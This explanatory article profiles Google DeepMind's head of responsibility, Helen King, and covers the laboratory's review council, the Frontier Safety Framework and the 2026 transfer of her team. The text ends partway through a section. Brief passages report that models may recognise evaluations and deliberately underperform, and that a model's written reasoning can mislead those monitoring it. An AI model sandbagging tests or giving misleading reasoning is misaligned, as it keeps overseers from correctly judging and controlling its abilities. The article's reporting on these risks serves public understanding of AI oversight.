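# Helen King of Google DeepMind: her career and her work as head of responsibility

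## Joining DeepMind and managing its research projects

Helen King leads the Responsibility group at Google, a team of about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI systems from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. She is a vice president, and in 2026 Google transferred her team to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, among other functions. Her post matters because the people who assess the risks of a model work for the company that wants to sell it. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a 2026 summary of an article in the Guardian, credits King with setting the laboratory's strategy for responsible AI. It also raises the question of whether the ethicists there can hold out against commercial pressure, now that so much of Google's future rests on the laboratory. Before she took up this work, King managed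 research projects at DeepMind. (She is neither the classicist nor the former police officer of the same name.)

### DeepMind before and after Google

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010, as Jennifer Beroshi of Google DeepMind recounts in Analysys Mason's *Google DeepMind’s vision*. They aimed from the start to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. Hassabis sold the company to Google in January 2014 and, according to Fortune (2026), turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg.

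For the next nine years DeepMind remained separate from Google's own AI researchers, including a team called Google Brain. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that DeepMind and Brain would merge as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) explains the merger as an attempt to keep up with rivals. People inside the company had tended to see DeepMind as a place for ideas without a direct use in Google's products. Google Research, the division that housed Brain, had produced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Google DeepMind lists the image generator Imagen among Brain's achievements.

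The merger is relevant to King's job because it brought the laboratory closer to products that the public uses. Alba and Love report that, before the merger, workers had told Bloomberg that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

### What a responsibility group does

In an AI company, "responsibility" means foreseeing what harm a system could do, checking whether it does, and advising on whether and how to release it. The work overlaps with legal compliance and with safety research, which aims to make systems behave as intended. But responsibility staff also have to consider that a system can work as intended, break no law, and still leave people worse off. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an effort to anticipate a wide range of risks and evaluate systems against them, and it names King as co-chair of the council that reviews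 the laboratory's research and projects.

Much of this work is getting people from different fields to look at the same project. DeepMind (2022) described a multidisciplinary leadership group with an advisory role. The Next Web (2023) reported that an internal review committee was made up of machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. They met regularly to discuss how to widen the benefits of a technology, whether to change an area of research, and which projects needed outside advice.

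King gave one example of such outside advice in a POLITICO interview, *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King* (Robertson, 2024). She recalled that when the laboratory was deciding on the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, staff consulted experts in biology, pharmaceuticals, biosecurity and human rights, and used what they heard to weigh the benefits of release against the risks. The choice of experts makes sense, since a tool that helps a drug developer might conceivably also help someone who wants to cause harm. King did not say what the experts advised or what the laboratory changed as a result, so the example illustrates the procedure better than its effect.

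Google also uses "responsibility" in a second, more promotional sense. In an article about the company's report on responsible AI, AI Magazine (2026) quotes the line that "responsibility is not only about stopping bad outcomes" and adds that it includes enabling good ones at scale. This is a reasonable aim for a company, but it means the same people have to look for a system's dangers and help spread its benefits, whereas an inspectorate would only look for the dangers.

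### When King joined

King's exact starting date is unknown. According to a summary of Fast Company's profile of her, she joined while DeepMind was still a start-up in "stealth mode", working without publicity. If so, she joined before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and came to Google through that sale.

Her own remarks are consistent with this account but do not prove it. She told Robertson in August 2024 that she had worked at the forefront of AI development and research "for over a decade", which places her in the field before late August 2014. That would also be true if she had started in the spring of 2014, a few months after the purchase, and she did not say that she had spent the whole decade at DeepMind. The summary of the profile is therefore the only evidence that she joined before the purchase. A search found no reliable sources on her education or earlier employers.

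### The Atari project

The earliest firm evidence of what King did at DeepMind is *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), published in *Nature* in February 2015. King is the fifteenth of its nineteen authors. Because the experiments and peer review came before publication, she was probably involved in the project by 2014.

The team built a program, the deep Q-network or DQN, that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. It received the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of available moves, but not the rules, and had to work out the rest by trial and error. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that earn as much reward as possible, in this case points.

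At the centre of the program is a neural network that takes in the screen *s* and gives each possible move *a* a value, written *Q(s, a)*. The value is an estimate of the points the program can expect if it makes that move now and plays well afterwards. During training the program makes a move, sees what happens, and adjusts the network so that *Q(s, a)* comes closer to

*r* + γ · max *Q(s′, a′)*

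where *r* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the next screen, and the last term is the value of the best move available there. The factor γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes distant points count for a little less than immediate ones. The values can be read off at any moment in a game. In Pong, while the ball is still far away, every move has a value of about 0.7, because there is time to recover from a bad one. When the ball is close and the paddle has to go up to meet it, "up" keeps its high value and "down" drops to about −0.9, close to the full cost of losing the point.

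The program stored its past play and trained on samples from that store, not only on what it had just seen. This technique is called experience replay. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), an account of the work for general readers, reports that performance fell severely when the team switched it off.

Mnih and colleagues tested the program on 49 games, using the same network design and settings for each. It did better than earlier machine learning methods in 43 of them. They also compared it with a person, on a scale where random play was 0% and a professional games tester's score was 100%. The program passed 75% in more than half of the games. In the abstract, they describe this as a level comparable to the professional's across the set, which is generous, since the program may have scored 75% or less in as many as 24 games. Some of its play was still impressive. In Breakout,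 where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the program learned after 600 rounds of training to dig a tunnel at one side and let the ball bounce around behind the wall.

A statement at the end of the paper lists each author's contributions by initials. One line reads, "K.K., H.K., S.L. and D.H. managed the project." H.K. is King, the only author with those initials, and the others are Koray Kavukcuoglu, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis. Legg and Hassabis had co-founded the company. All three men are also credited with conceiving the problem and the technical framework. King is credited only with managing the project, not with work on the algorithms, the testing platform or the writing.

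Mnih and colleagues don't define "managed", but their division of labour suggests what the work involved. Four people developed and tested the algorithms and nine created the testing platform, with only Andrei Rusu in both groups. The algorithms needed a platform that could run 49 different games in the same way, and the comparison with people needed a professional tester to play them too. It is a fair guess that King helped coordinate all this, but we can't tell how the four listed managers shared the work.

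### Memory, mazes, speech and scenes

King's next credit of this kind came in October 2016, again in Nature, for the differentiable neural computer. This is a neural network with a separate memory that it can write to and read from, somewhat as a computer uses its working memory. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, describe how it answered questions about invented stories, family trees and a map of the London Underground. It also solved a block puzzle, while a standard network without the external memory failed to complete the training course in any of 20 attempts. The contribution statement resembles the one from 2015. It lists King as one of five people who managed the project, and the other four, Alex Graves, Greg Wayne, Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis, also have scientific credits. The journal received the manuscript on 5 January 2016, so much of this work must have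 taken place in 2015.

In December 2016 King and 20 co-authors published *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016). *DeepMind Lab* presents a three-dimensional game world for training and testing AI agents, built on the engine of the commercial shooting game Quake III Arena. An agent sees the world in first person and has to find its way through mazes, play laser tag, or gather fruit, gaining points for apples and melons and losing them for lemons. The game pauses after each view until the agent chooses its next action. DeepMind's researchers were already using the platform for several other projects when they published it.

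King is one of 22 authors on *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017), a speech synthesis paper whose results had an immediate commercial use. DeepMind's existing system, WaveNet, produced very natural speech but had to generate the sound one sample at a time. On the hardware used for the paper's tests, it generated 172 samples a second. High-quality audio needs 24,000, so one second of speech took more than two minutes. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the first while generating all the samples at once, and it produced more than 500,000 a second. Listeners rated the two equally, at 4.41 out of 5. Google put the faster version into its voice assistant, Google Assistant, where it served millions of users. According to the paper's acknowledgements, fitting the model into Google's production systems took as much effort as the research. Neither this paper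 nor the one on DeepMind Lab has a statement of contributions, so King's role in both has to be inferred from the other papers.

King co-authored two more papers in 2018. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018), published in Nature, is about how artificial agents can find their way around. In June of that year, Eslami (2018) and 21 co-authors, including King, published a paper in Science on a system that takes a few pictures of a scene as input and predicts how the scene would look from another position. Given several views from inside a maze it had never encountered, the system could draw the maze from above, and its predictions improved with more views. It learned this without human labels, though only in computer-generated scenes. The paper's contribution statement lists H.K. among eight people who "managed, advised,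 and contributed ideas to the project". This is looser than the earlier wording, and King may have done any or all of these things.

Author lists are useful evidence about a manager because they are dated and come from the people she worked with. They show King working on DeepMind's research projects from about 2014 to 2018, in fields as different as video games and speech, and whenever they specify her role, it is management. Running projects was probably her regular job, since scientists in three separate teams credited her this way.

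The six papers are poor evidence of how much she decided. Managing a project is different from managing the people on it, and the papers don't show whether the researchers reported to her or whether she could have stopped a line of work. They also don't give her job title or show when she moved from managing research to judging its risks. Projects that failed, or that DeepMind kept to itself, have no published author list, so the six papers are probably a sample of her work that leans towards successes.

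## Her titles in responsibility and the council that reviews projects

King moved from managing research to judging its risks sometime between 2018 and 2024, but no dated source covers the change. The last paper that credits her with helping to manage a project appeared in June 2018. The earliest dated source for a title in responsibility is the POLITICO newsletter of 23 August 2024, in which Robertson introduced her as Google DeepMind's "senior director of responsibility". She had probably held the job for a while, because she told him she was particularly proud of the launch of the Frontier Safety Framework, the laboratory's protocols for models that could cause severe harm.

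Her promotion to vice president is easier to date. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), a post on Google's blog last updated on 18 February 2026, gives her title in the byline as "Vice President, Responsibility, Google DeepMind", so she was promoted within 18 months after the POLITICO interview. She was probably promoted within the first six of those months, because a search listing shows a copy of Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, stored on 22 February 2025, that already gives her title as "VP, Responsibility". Search listings sometimes pair an old date with newer text, so this is not certain.

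Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that DeepMind helped to found, used the same title when it appointed her to its board. She seems to have kept the title after her team's transfer, which DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates to early September. A 24 November copy of the laboratory's page still lists her as vice president and co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, though the page may have been out of date.

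### How the council reviews a model

King co-chairs the council with Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, who joined DeepMind in 2018 from the online learning company Coursera. Ibrahim runs operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications and personnel, according to the World Economic Forum profile *Lila Ibrahim*.

Ibrahim was shaping the review process years before any source connects King with it. In *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* (Ibrahim, 2022), she recalls that one of her first initiatives was to formalise the leadership group that advised on DeepMind's research. She gave it no name or specific objective until it had met several times, because she wanted people to talk candidly first. In September 2022 DeepMind called its review body the Institutional Review Committee. By October 2023 it had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which is very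 probably the same body under a new name. DeepMind said in 2023 that the council had been meeting for more than five years, and the sentence introducing it on DeepMind's website begins almost exactly like the one that introduced the committee in 2022.

The fullest account of the procedure is a statement that Google DeepMind (2023) prepared for the British government before that autumn's AI Safety Summit. A review starts well before the council meets, when a team called Responsible Development and Innovation talks to researchers who want to build or update a model and works out whether it could pose ethical or safety risks. If it could, the team and the developers carry out an Ethics and Safety Assessment. The assessment has a standard form and sets out specific risks and benefits, how they might come about, and how the developers intend to address the risks. The team and the developers revise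 it as the model develops, sometimes with advice from outside experts.

Leading models also go through evaluations, structured tests of what a system can do and how it behaves. In 2023 the tests for DeepMind's released language models covered harmful content and fairness, and the laboratory was still developing tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later family of Google models, a group outside the development team runs what the laboratory calls assurance evaluations before release. The group uses held-back data, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

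The assessment and the test results then go to the council, a rotating group of senior leaders from across the laboratory. The council reviews early assessments of new capabilities while a model is in development, gives the developers feedback, and reviews the assurance results before release. It can recommend that a project go ahead, stop, or continue under certain safety and ethics conditions.

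The council can also ask for new safety work. For example, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper from the laboratory, reviews of early multimodal models (which handle more than one kind of material, such as text and images) showed that the laboratory needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias across different combinations of input and output. DeepMind also credits the council with sometimes prompting new safeguards, such as SynthID, its tool for watermarking AI-generated material.

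It is harder to establish whether the council makes the final decision on a release. According to *Imagen 3* (2024), the paper on one of Google's image generators, the council reviews a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions". A year later, *Gemini 2.5* says only that the council "informs release decisions". Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) assigns the launch decision to executives with expertise in responsible AI. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", and its passage on governance forums doesn't mention the council.

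Most of this evidence suggests that the council advises and someone else approves. The 2023 statement, too, mentions only recommendations. The difference would matter little if the same people sat on both the council and the Launch Review forum, but Google doesn't explain how the two are related.

DeepMind names the council's two chairs but not its other members. It describes what goes into a review, but not how the council settles disagreements, whether developers may ignore a recommendation, or how many projects the council has stopped or delayed. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

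### The principles and the other review bodies

The council judges projects against Google's AI Principles, which the company introduced in 2018. The version in the 2023 statement has seven objectives, including social benefit, safety, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias. It also rules out four kinds of work: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights.

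Google revised the principles in early 2025. Its February report describes the new version under three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative partnership) and mentions no excluded kinds of work. The main test in the new version is whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. The old version applied this test only to projects with a material risk of harm, and it also banned some kinds of work outright. Reviewers can apply a ban on weapons without much debate, but a comparison of benefits and risks depends far more on who makes it, and the people who propose a project will usually have a large benefit in mind.

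Several other bodies at Google have similar names and related tasks. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from powerful future systems and works closely with King's council. The Responsible AI Council, mentioned in the 2023 statement, is a Google-wide group of senior executives who consider new or high-risk issues. The AGI Futures Council consists of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and makes recommendations on long-term questions.

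Google applications built on the laboratory's models go through their own launch reviews, so King's council may have examined a model without examining every product that uses it.

### The release of AlphaFold

King gave Robertson the release of AlphaFold as her example of outside advice, and it is a well-documented case of such a review. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) contains much of the detail she left out. Its five authors include Ibrahim but not King. No source records King taking part in the review, so she may well have been describing one that other people led.

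DeepMind staff began to consider the possible consequences of publishing AlphaFold while preparing for the 2020 round of CASP, when they saw that it might do very well. CASP is a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have only recently determined. The staff lacked expertise in many of the relevant areas, so they consulted more than 30 leading figures in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. King says they also consulted people from the pharmaceutical industry.

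DeepMind was cautious at first, concerned that someone might use AlphaFold to cause harm, by accident or on purpose. After discussions with experts, it concluded that the system would not make this meaningfully easier, because anyone who wants to do harm with proteins faces many practical obstacles besides working out their shape. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access. They also urged DeepMind to give hands-on support to underfunded fields, such as research on neglected tropical diseases, so that the release would not widen existing gaps.

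DeepMind initially considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts wanted them published with clear labels, and DeepMind agreed. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that low confidence is a good sign that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape to predict.

The Institutional Review Committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in Nature along with the code, and later added an online tool that predicts a structure from any protein sequence a user enters. It also opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body. The database at first covered every protein in the human body, and by September 2022 it held more than 200 million structures. DeepMind also partnered with groups working on neglected diseases, including Chagas disease and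 leishmaniasis. It knew of no misuse at that point.

The outside experts influenced this release, and the decision on low-confidence predictions is good evidence that consultation can improve a product. But they pushed DeepMind to publish more, so the case can't show what happens when reviewers want to hold back something the company is eager to launch. The account is also DeepMind's own, written after AlphaFold had become a success.

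DeepMind followed a similar procedure for AlphaFold 3, a version released in May 2024 that also predicts how proteins and other molecules interact. According to Google's 2025 report, DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts during AlphaFold's development, including specialists in virology, DNA synthesis and national security. The ethics and safety assessment compared the model with what biologists could already get from other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures. This is a sensible approach, because the risk depends on how much a new tool adds to what a malicious user already has. A "council of senior internal experts", presumably the Responsibility and Safety Council, then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback. King was senior director of responsibility by August 2024 and may have taken part, but the report doesn't describe the feedback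 or any resulting changes.

### A company that reviews itself

The main objection to this system is that the council's members lead the laboratory whose work they review. One of its two chairs, Ibrahim, also oversees business operations and growth, according to The Next Web. She therefore has reason to want products released on time as well as safe. The pressure to launch has also grown, and the same outlet reports that Hassabis has called the AI race "wartime".

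In an open letter to Hassabis, the campaign group PauseAI (2025) objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety evaluation report, and that the document it published a month later was minimal. PauseAI called this a breach of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The commitments require companies to be open about their testing, including whether outsiders such as governments take part. King had praised them to Robertson the previous August as an example of companies agreeing on "specific steps".

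PauseAI's complaint concerns disclosure, and it doesn't show that Google skipped the tests or that the council failed to meet. Still, publication is one of the few ways outsiders can check a company's review of itself, so a late report is a loss. The fuller *Gemini 2.5* report says that outside groups, including "a government body", test models with new capabilities or much better performance. For Gemini 3, Google's 2026 report was more specific, naming the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

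King's answer to the problem of self-review, as far as she has given one, is to bring in outsiders. She told Robertson that a company should first assemble a team from several disciplines and then engage third parties who can "introduce a position we might not have thought about". The AlphaFold case supports her on that. Outside experts can point out risks a company has missed, but the objection to self-review is about the company's interests, and the experts can't make it act on their advice. In the reviews DeepMind has described, the laboratory consulted outside experts, but its own people made the decision.

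Outsiders could more easily check such a decision against clear standards set in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Google DeepMind gives more detail than other companies on what goes into its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough. But it finds no stated safety margin, no quantified level of confidence and no measurable steps for deciding that a risk is acceptable. In its 2023 statement, DeepMind accepted that internal review would not be enough to win public confidence. It wrote that a system of outside assurance and certification would have to develop around the testing of the most advanced models.

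## The Frontier Safety Framework and her views on testing AI

The Frontier Safety Framework is the closest thing Google has to safety standards set in advance, and King has helped to present it since the beginning. It describes which abilities would make a model capable of severe harm, how Google DeepMind tests for them, and what it does when it finds them. King and two colleagues announced the framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). They wrote that these risks were beyond the reach of models at the time, and that they aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025.

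King also signed the announcement of the third version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The credits for the second version, from February 2025, name five people who developed the update and list King among nine who led the work, alongside Hassabis and the general counsel, Tom Lue (Google DeepMind, 2025). Dragan and colleagues credit a specialist Frontier Safety Team with coordinating the first version. So King had a senior role in the framework, much as she had in the research projects, but nothing shows which thresholds or tests she shaped.

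Google DeepMind published the current version of the framework, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. It added a short note about the update to the post King had signed in September 2025 instead of writing a new one. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 3.1 was still the newest version in late September 2026.

### How the framework works

The framework's first version covered four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a different set of four. Three concern the risk of people misusing a model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or manipulate others on a large scale. The fourth combines machine learning research with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

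In each area, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so, which they call the critical capability level. For weapons, a model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. There are five critical levels and two tracked ones.

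The laboratory assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company, although it may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as sharing the model with a few trusted testers. An updated model needs another full assessment only if it has become more capable in a way that could undermine the original case for release.

The framework relies mainly on early-warning evaluations, which estimate how close a model is to a critical level. Testers try to give the model suitable software and computing power, because a model with good tools can often do things it can't do without them. Each critical level has an alert threshold just below it, which must be low enough that a model reaches it before the critical level, even if the model improves between assessments.

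When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. Most plans add two kinds of safeguards. Security measures make it harder to steal or tamper with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or checking who its users are.

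A response plan may also include changing the alert threshold, if staff judge that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense when the threshold was badly set, but it also allows the company to change the threshold after a model has crossed it.

The recommended security depends on the level. Google DeepMind uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and adds its own step, Security Level 2+, designed for threats from insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It recommends that level of security for all three kinds of misuse. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends Security Level 4, but says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

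A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, and the laboratory may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework's three-sentence section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate problems, but it doesn't identify this function or name any person or committee. King's council may well be involved, since it reviews models. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security but calls the governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

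The rules for accepting a misuse risk leave plenty of room for that judgement. Reviewers may consider, among other things, what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weak safeguards, Google's release adds little danger, because a malicious user could use the rival's model instead. This reasoning is sound for a single release, and the laboratory used a similar comparison when it assessed AlphaFold 3. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind partly acknowledges this problem, writing that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

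### AI that speeds up AI research

One of the critical levels, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", shows how hard it is to define a test for a risk. A model reaches this level when the laboratory has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The fear is that more powerful models would then arrive faster than society could adapt, and that anyone who stole such a model could also make rapid progress. The framework recommends Security Level 3 for models at this level, one level above its recommendation for weapons risks.

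For most dangers, testers have to allow for outsiders who may put far more effort than they do into drawing out a model's abilities. For AI research, however, Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it can also check whether the pace of its own progress has changed.

It did so for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory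 attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

On those findings, the model had not reached the level. But the result depends on the laboratory's explanation of its own success, and one would also expect an above-trend score if AI had started to speed up the research. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the laboratory's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His statement and the test result can both be true, since AI may do a growing share of the work without pushing progress above its usual rate. Still, much depends on the word "substantially", which the definition does not quantify.

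Another weakness of this level is that its definition refers to an acceleration that has already happened, so the laboratory can confirm that a model has reached the level only after progress has sped up. Any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold.

### What King thinks of evaluations

In August 2024, three months after the framework's launch, POLITICO asked King to name an overhyped technology, and she chose tools for evaluating AI. She said the attention they were getting was "somewhat premature" because people still did not agree on how evaluations should work or what made one good. But she thought the tools would become crucial, and she praised efforts to pay for independent research, including the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

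It is an unusual choice for someone whose framework depends on evaluations, and it makes her more credible on the subject. Dragan and other colleagues held much the same view and had described the underlying research as "nascent". Version 3.1 of the framework, published 20 months after the interview, still warns that assessments will often be partly subjective. Newer models have added another difficulty. If a model can recognise a test and hold back, a low score is no longer good evidence that it lacks the ability. The weapons chapter of Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

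King also told Robertson that people meant different things by "red-teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. She wanted a rigorous discussion of the term before legislators went too far in specifying requirements. Google's own framework supports her point by using the term in two ways. In its passages on deployment, red-teaming is a way to test whether a model's safeguards hold up against misuse, while in the passage on security it means simulating an attack on the company by a well-resourced group. A company might satisfy a law that merely required "red-teaming" with either kind of test, and could pass one while being badly exposed to the threat covered by the other.

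King thinks governments should work with industry, academia and civil society to agree on what such terms mean and to make evaluations more consistent across companies and countries. She works for a company that these laws would regulate, and a call to settle definitions first can easily become a reason to delay. But she objected to over-specified requirements, not to legislation as such, and her point about vague terms would be just as valid coming from a regulator. She didn't, however, say how long legislators should wait or how much agreement would be enough.

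She did see progress, citing the new AI safety institutes in ten countries and the European Union, and a meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study where scientific experts had worked on guidance for evaluation. She also thought outside specialists should inform a company's decisions, a view she illustrated with AlphaFold.

King discussed AI and persuasion before the framework had a level for manipulation. Asked for a book that had shaped her idea of the future, she chose *Yes!* by Noah Goldstein, Steve Martin and Robert Cialdini, which is about the psychology of persuasion. She said she often wondered how its lessons would apply once AI systems could influence people's decisions, and that colleagues were thinking about this too. Thirteen months later, Flynn and colleagues announced a manipulation level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and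 substantially" in high-stakes situations. They traced the level to the laboratory's earlier research on manipulation, and there is no evidence that King proposed it. The current framework still labels it exploratory.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long report on assistants that act on a user's behalf, also covers this subject. King is one of its more than 50 authors, so readers can't trace any particular argument to her.

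By February 2025, King was more hopeful about checking models through the intermediate steps they write out before answering. Models that do this, called reasoning models, had become common, and she thought they might give researchers more insight into how a model works. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), she compared this to a school exam that asks pupils to show their reasoning. The article, published on 4 February, still gave her title as senior director, so her promotion to vice president probably came later.

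The comparison with an exam also holds in a way she may not have intended. A pupil can write down working that isn't how they got the answer, and a model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Version 3.1 of the framework nevertheless gives monitoring this reasoning as an example of a safeguard for high-risk uses of models inside the company, so the laboratory relies on it to some extent. The framework also lists other protections, such as limiting what a model can do and auditing it.

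### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

British parliamentarians and PauseAI complained that Google was late in publishing safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The missing document was a model card, which briefly describes a model's limitations, safeguards and safety performance.

In response, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had gone through both development and assurance evaluations before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but the company had still not published a model card a week later.

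When the card did appear, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune called it meagre and worrisome. Google said a fuller report would follow "once per model family". The expert worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the detailed report would come out after the 2.5 series became "generally available". Google still classed the model as a preview. On 9 May, more than six weeks after the model's release, the full report had not appeared.

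Google's reply didn't answer the critics, who wanted to see the results while people were deciding whether to use and trust the model. Calling a model a preview doesn't make it safer for those who already have access. Google has a better argument on the framework, which deals mainly with testing and safeguards. In the passage on disclosure, Google says it aims to alert governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A late model card for an ordinary release doesn't violate that emergency plan. The complaint is much stronger under the Seoul commitments, in which Google promised to disclose what its models could and couldn't do.

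Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon. Its safety report is over 90 pages long and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and independent testing. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the model's card to 13 October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) published the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* the same day. King had signed the framework posts of 2024 and 2025 but is not in this post's byline. Google had moved her team to Global Affairs the month before, though the byline alone can't show whether the move changed her part in the work.

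## The 2026 transfer of her team to Google's Global Affairs division

Google moved King's team as part of a larger reorganisation that began with a change in Google DeepMind's leadership. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed the day-to-day running of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis's new role would let him concentrate on the long-term course of artificial general intelligence.

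King had worked with both men for more than a decade, and all three had helped to manage the Atari project. In his message, Pichai credits Kavukcuoglu with leading the way on that project and on WaveNet, the speech system that King later helped to speed up. Kavukcuoglu's new remit covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Pichai doesn't mention responsibility work, though he may not have listed everything.

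Kavukcuoglu took over when Google was trying to catch up with its rivals. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

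On 6 August Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole laboratory that daily work would stay the same and that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure, according to *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). Cai doesn't name the teams. King's team may have been among them, although "nontechnical" doesn't fit people who test models for weapons risks very well.

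### The team and its work

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the transfer in late August, after seeing the internal email that announced it. Drecksler (2026) summarises Woo's report in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* and describes two main tasks.

The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Frontier Safety Framework has a critical capability level for these risks, so King's team probably supplies some of the evidence on whether a model has reached it.

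The team also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. This research is very different from checking a model for weapons risks, which testers can do before anyone outside the company has used it. Psychological effects may appear only after months of conversation, and in some users much more than others. A chatbot could make a lonely person more withdrawn without ever giving an answer that breaks a rule. Even a rare effect would matter. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, so an effect on one in a thousand would involve more than 950,000 people.

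DIGITIMES also mentions a worry inside the company that the team would become less able to identify cybersecurity threats in new models. This suggests that the team's responsibilities go beyond the two tasks in Drecksler's summary.

### Why members of the team objected

Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building.

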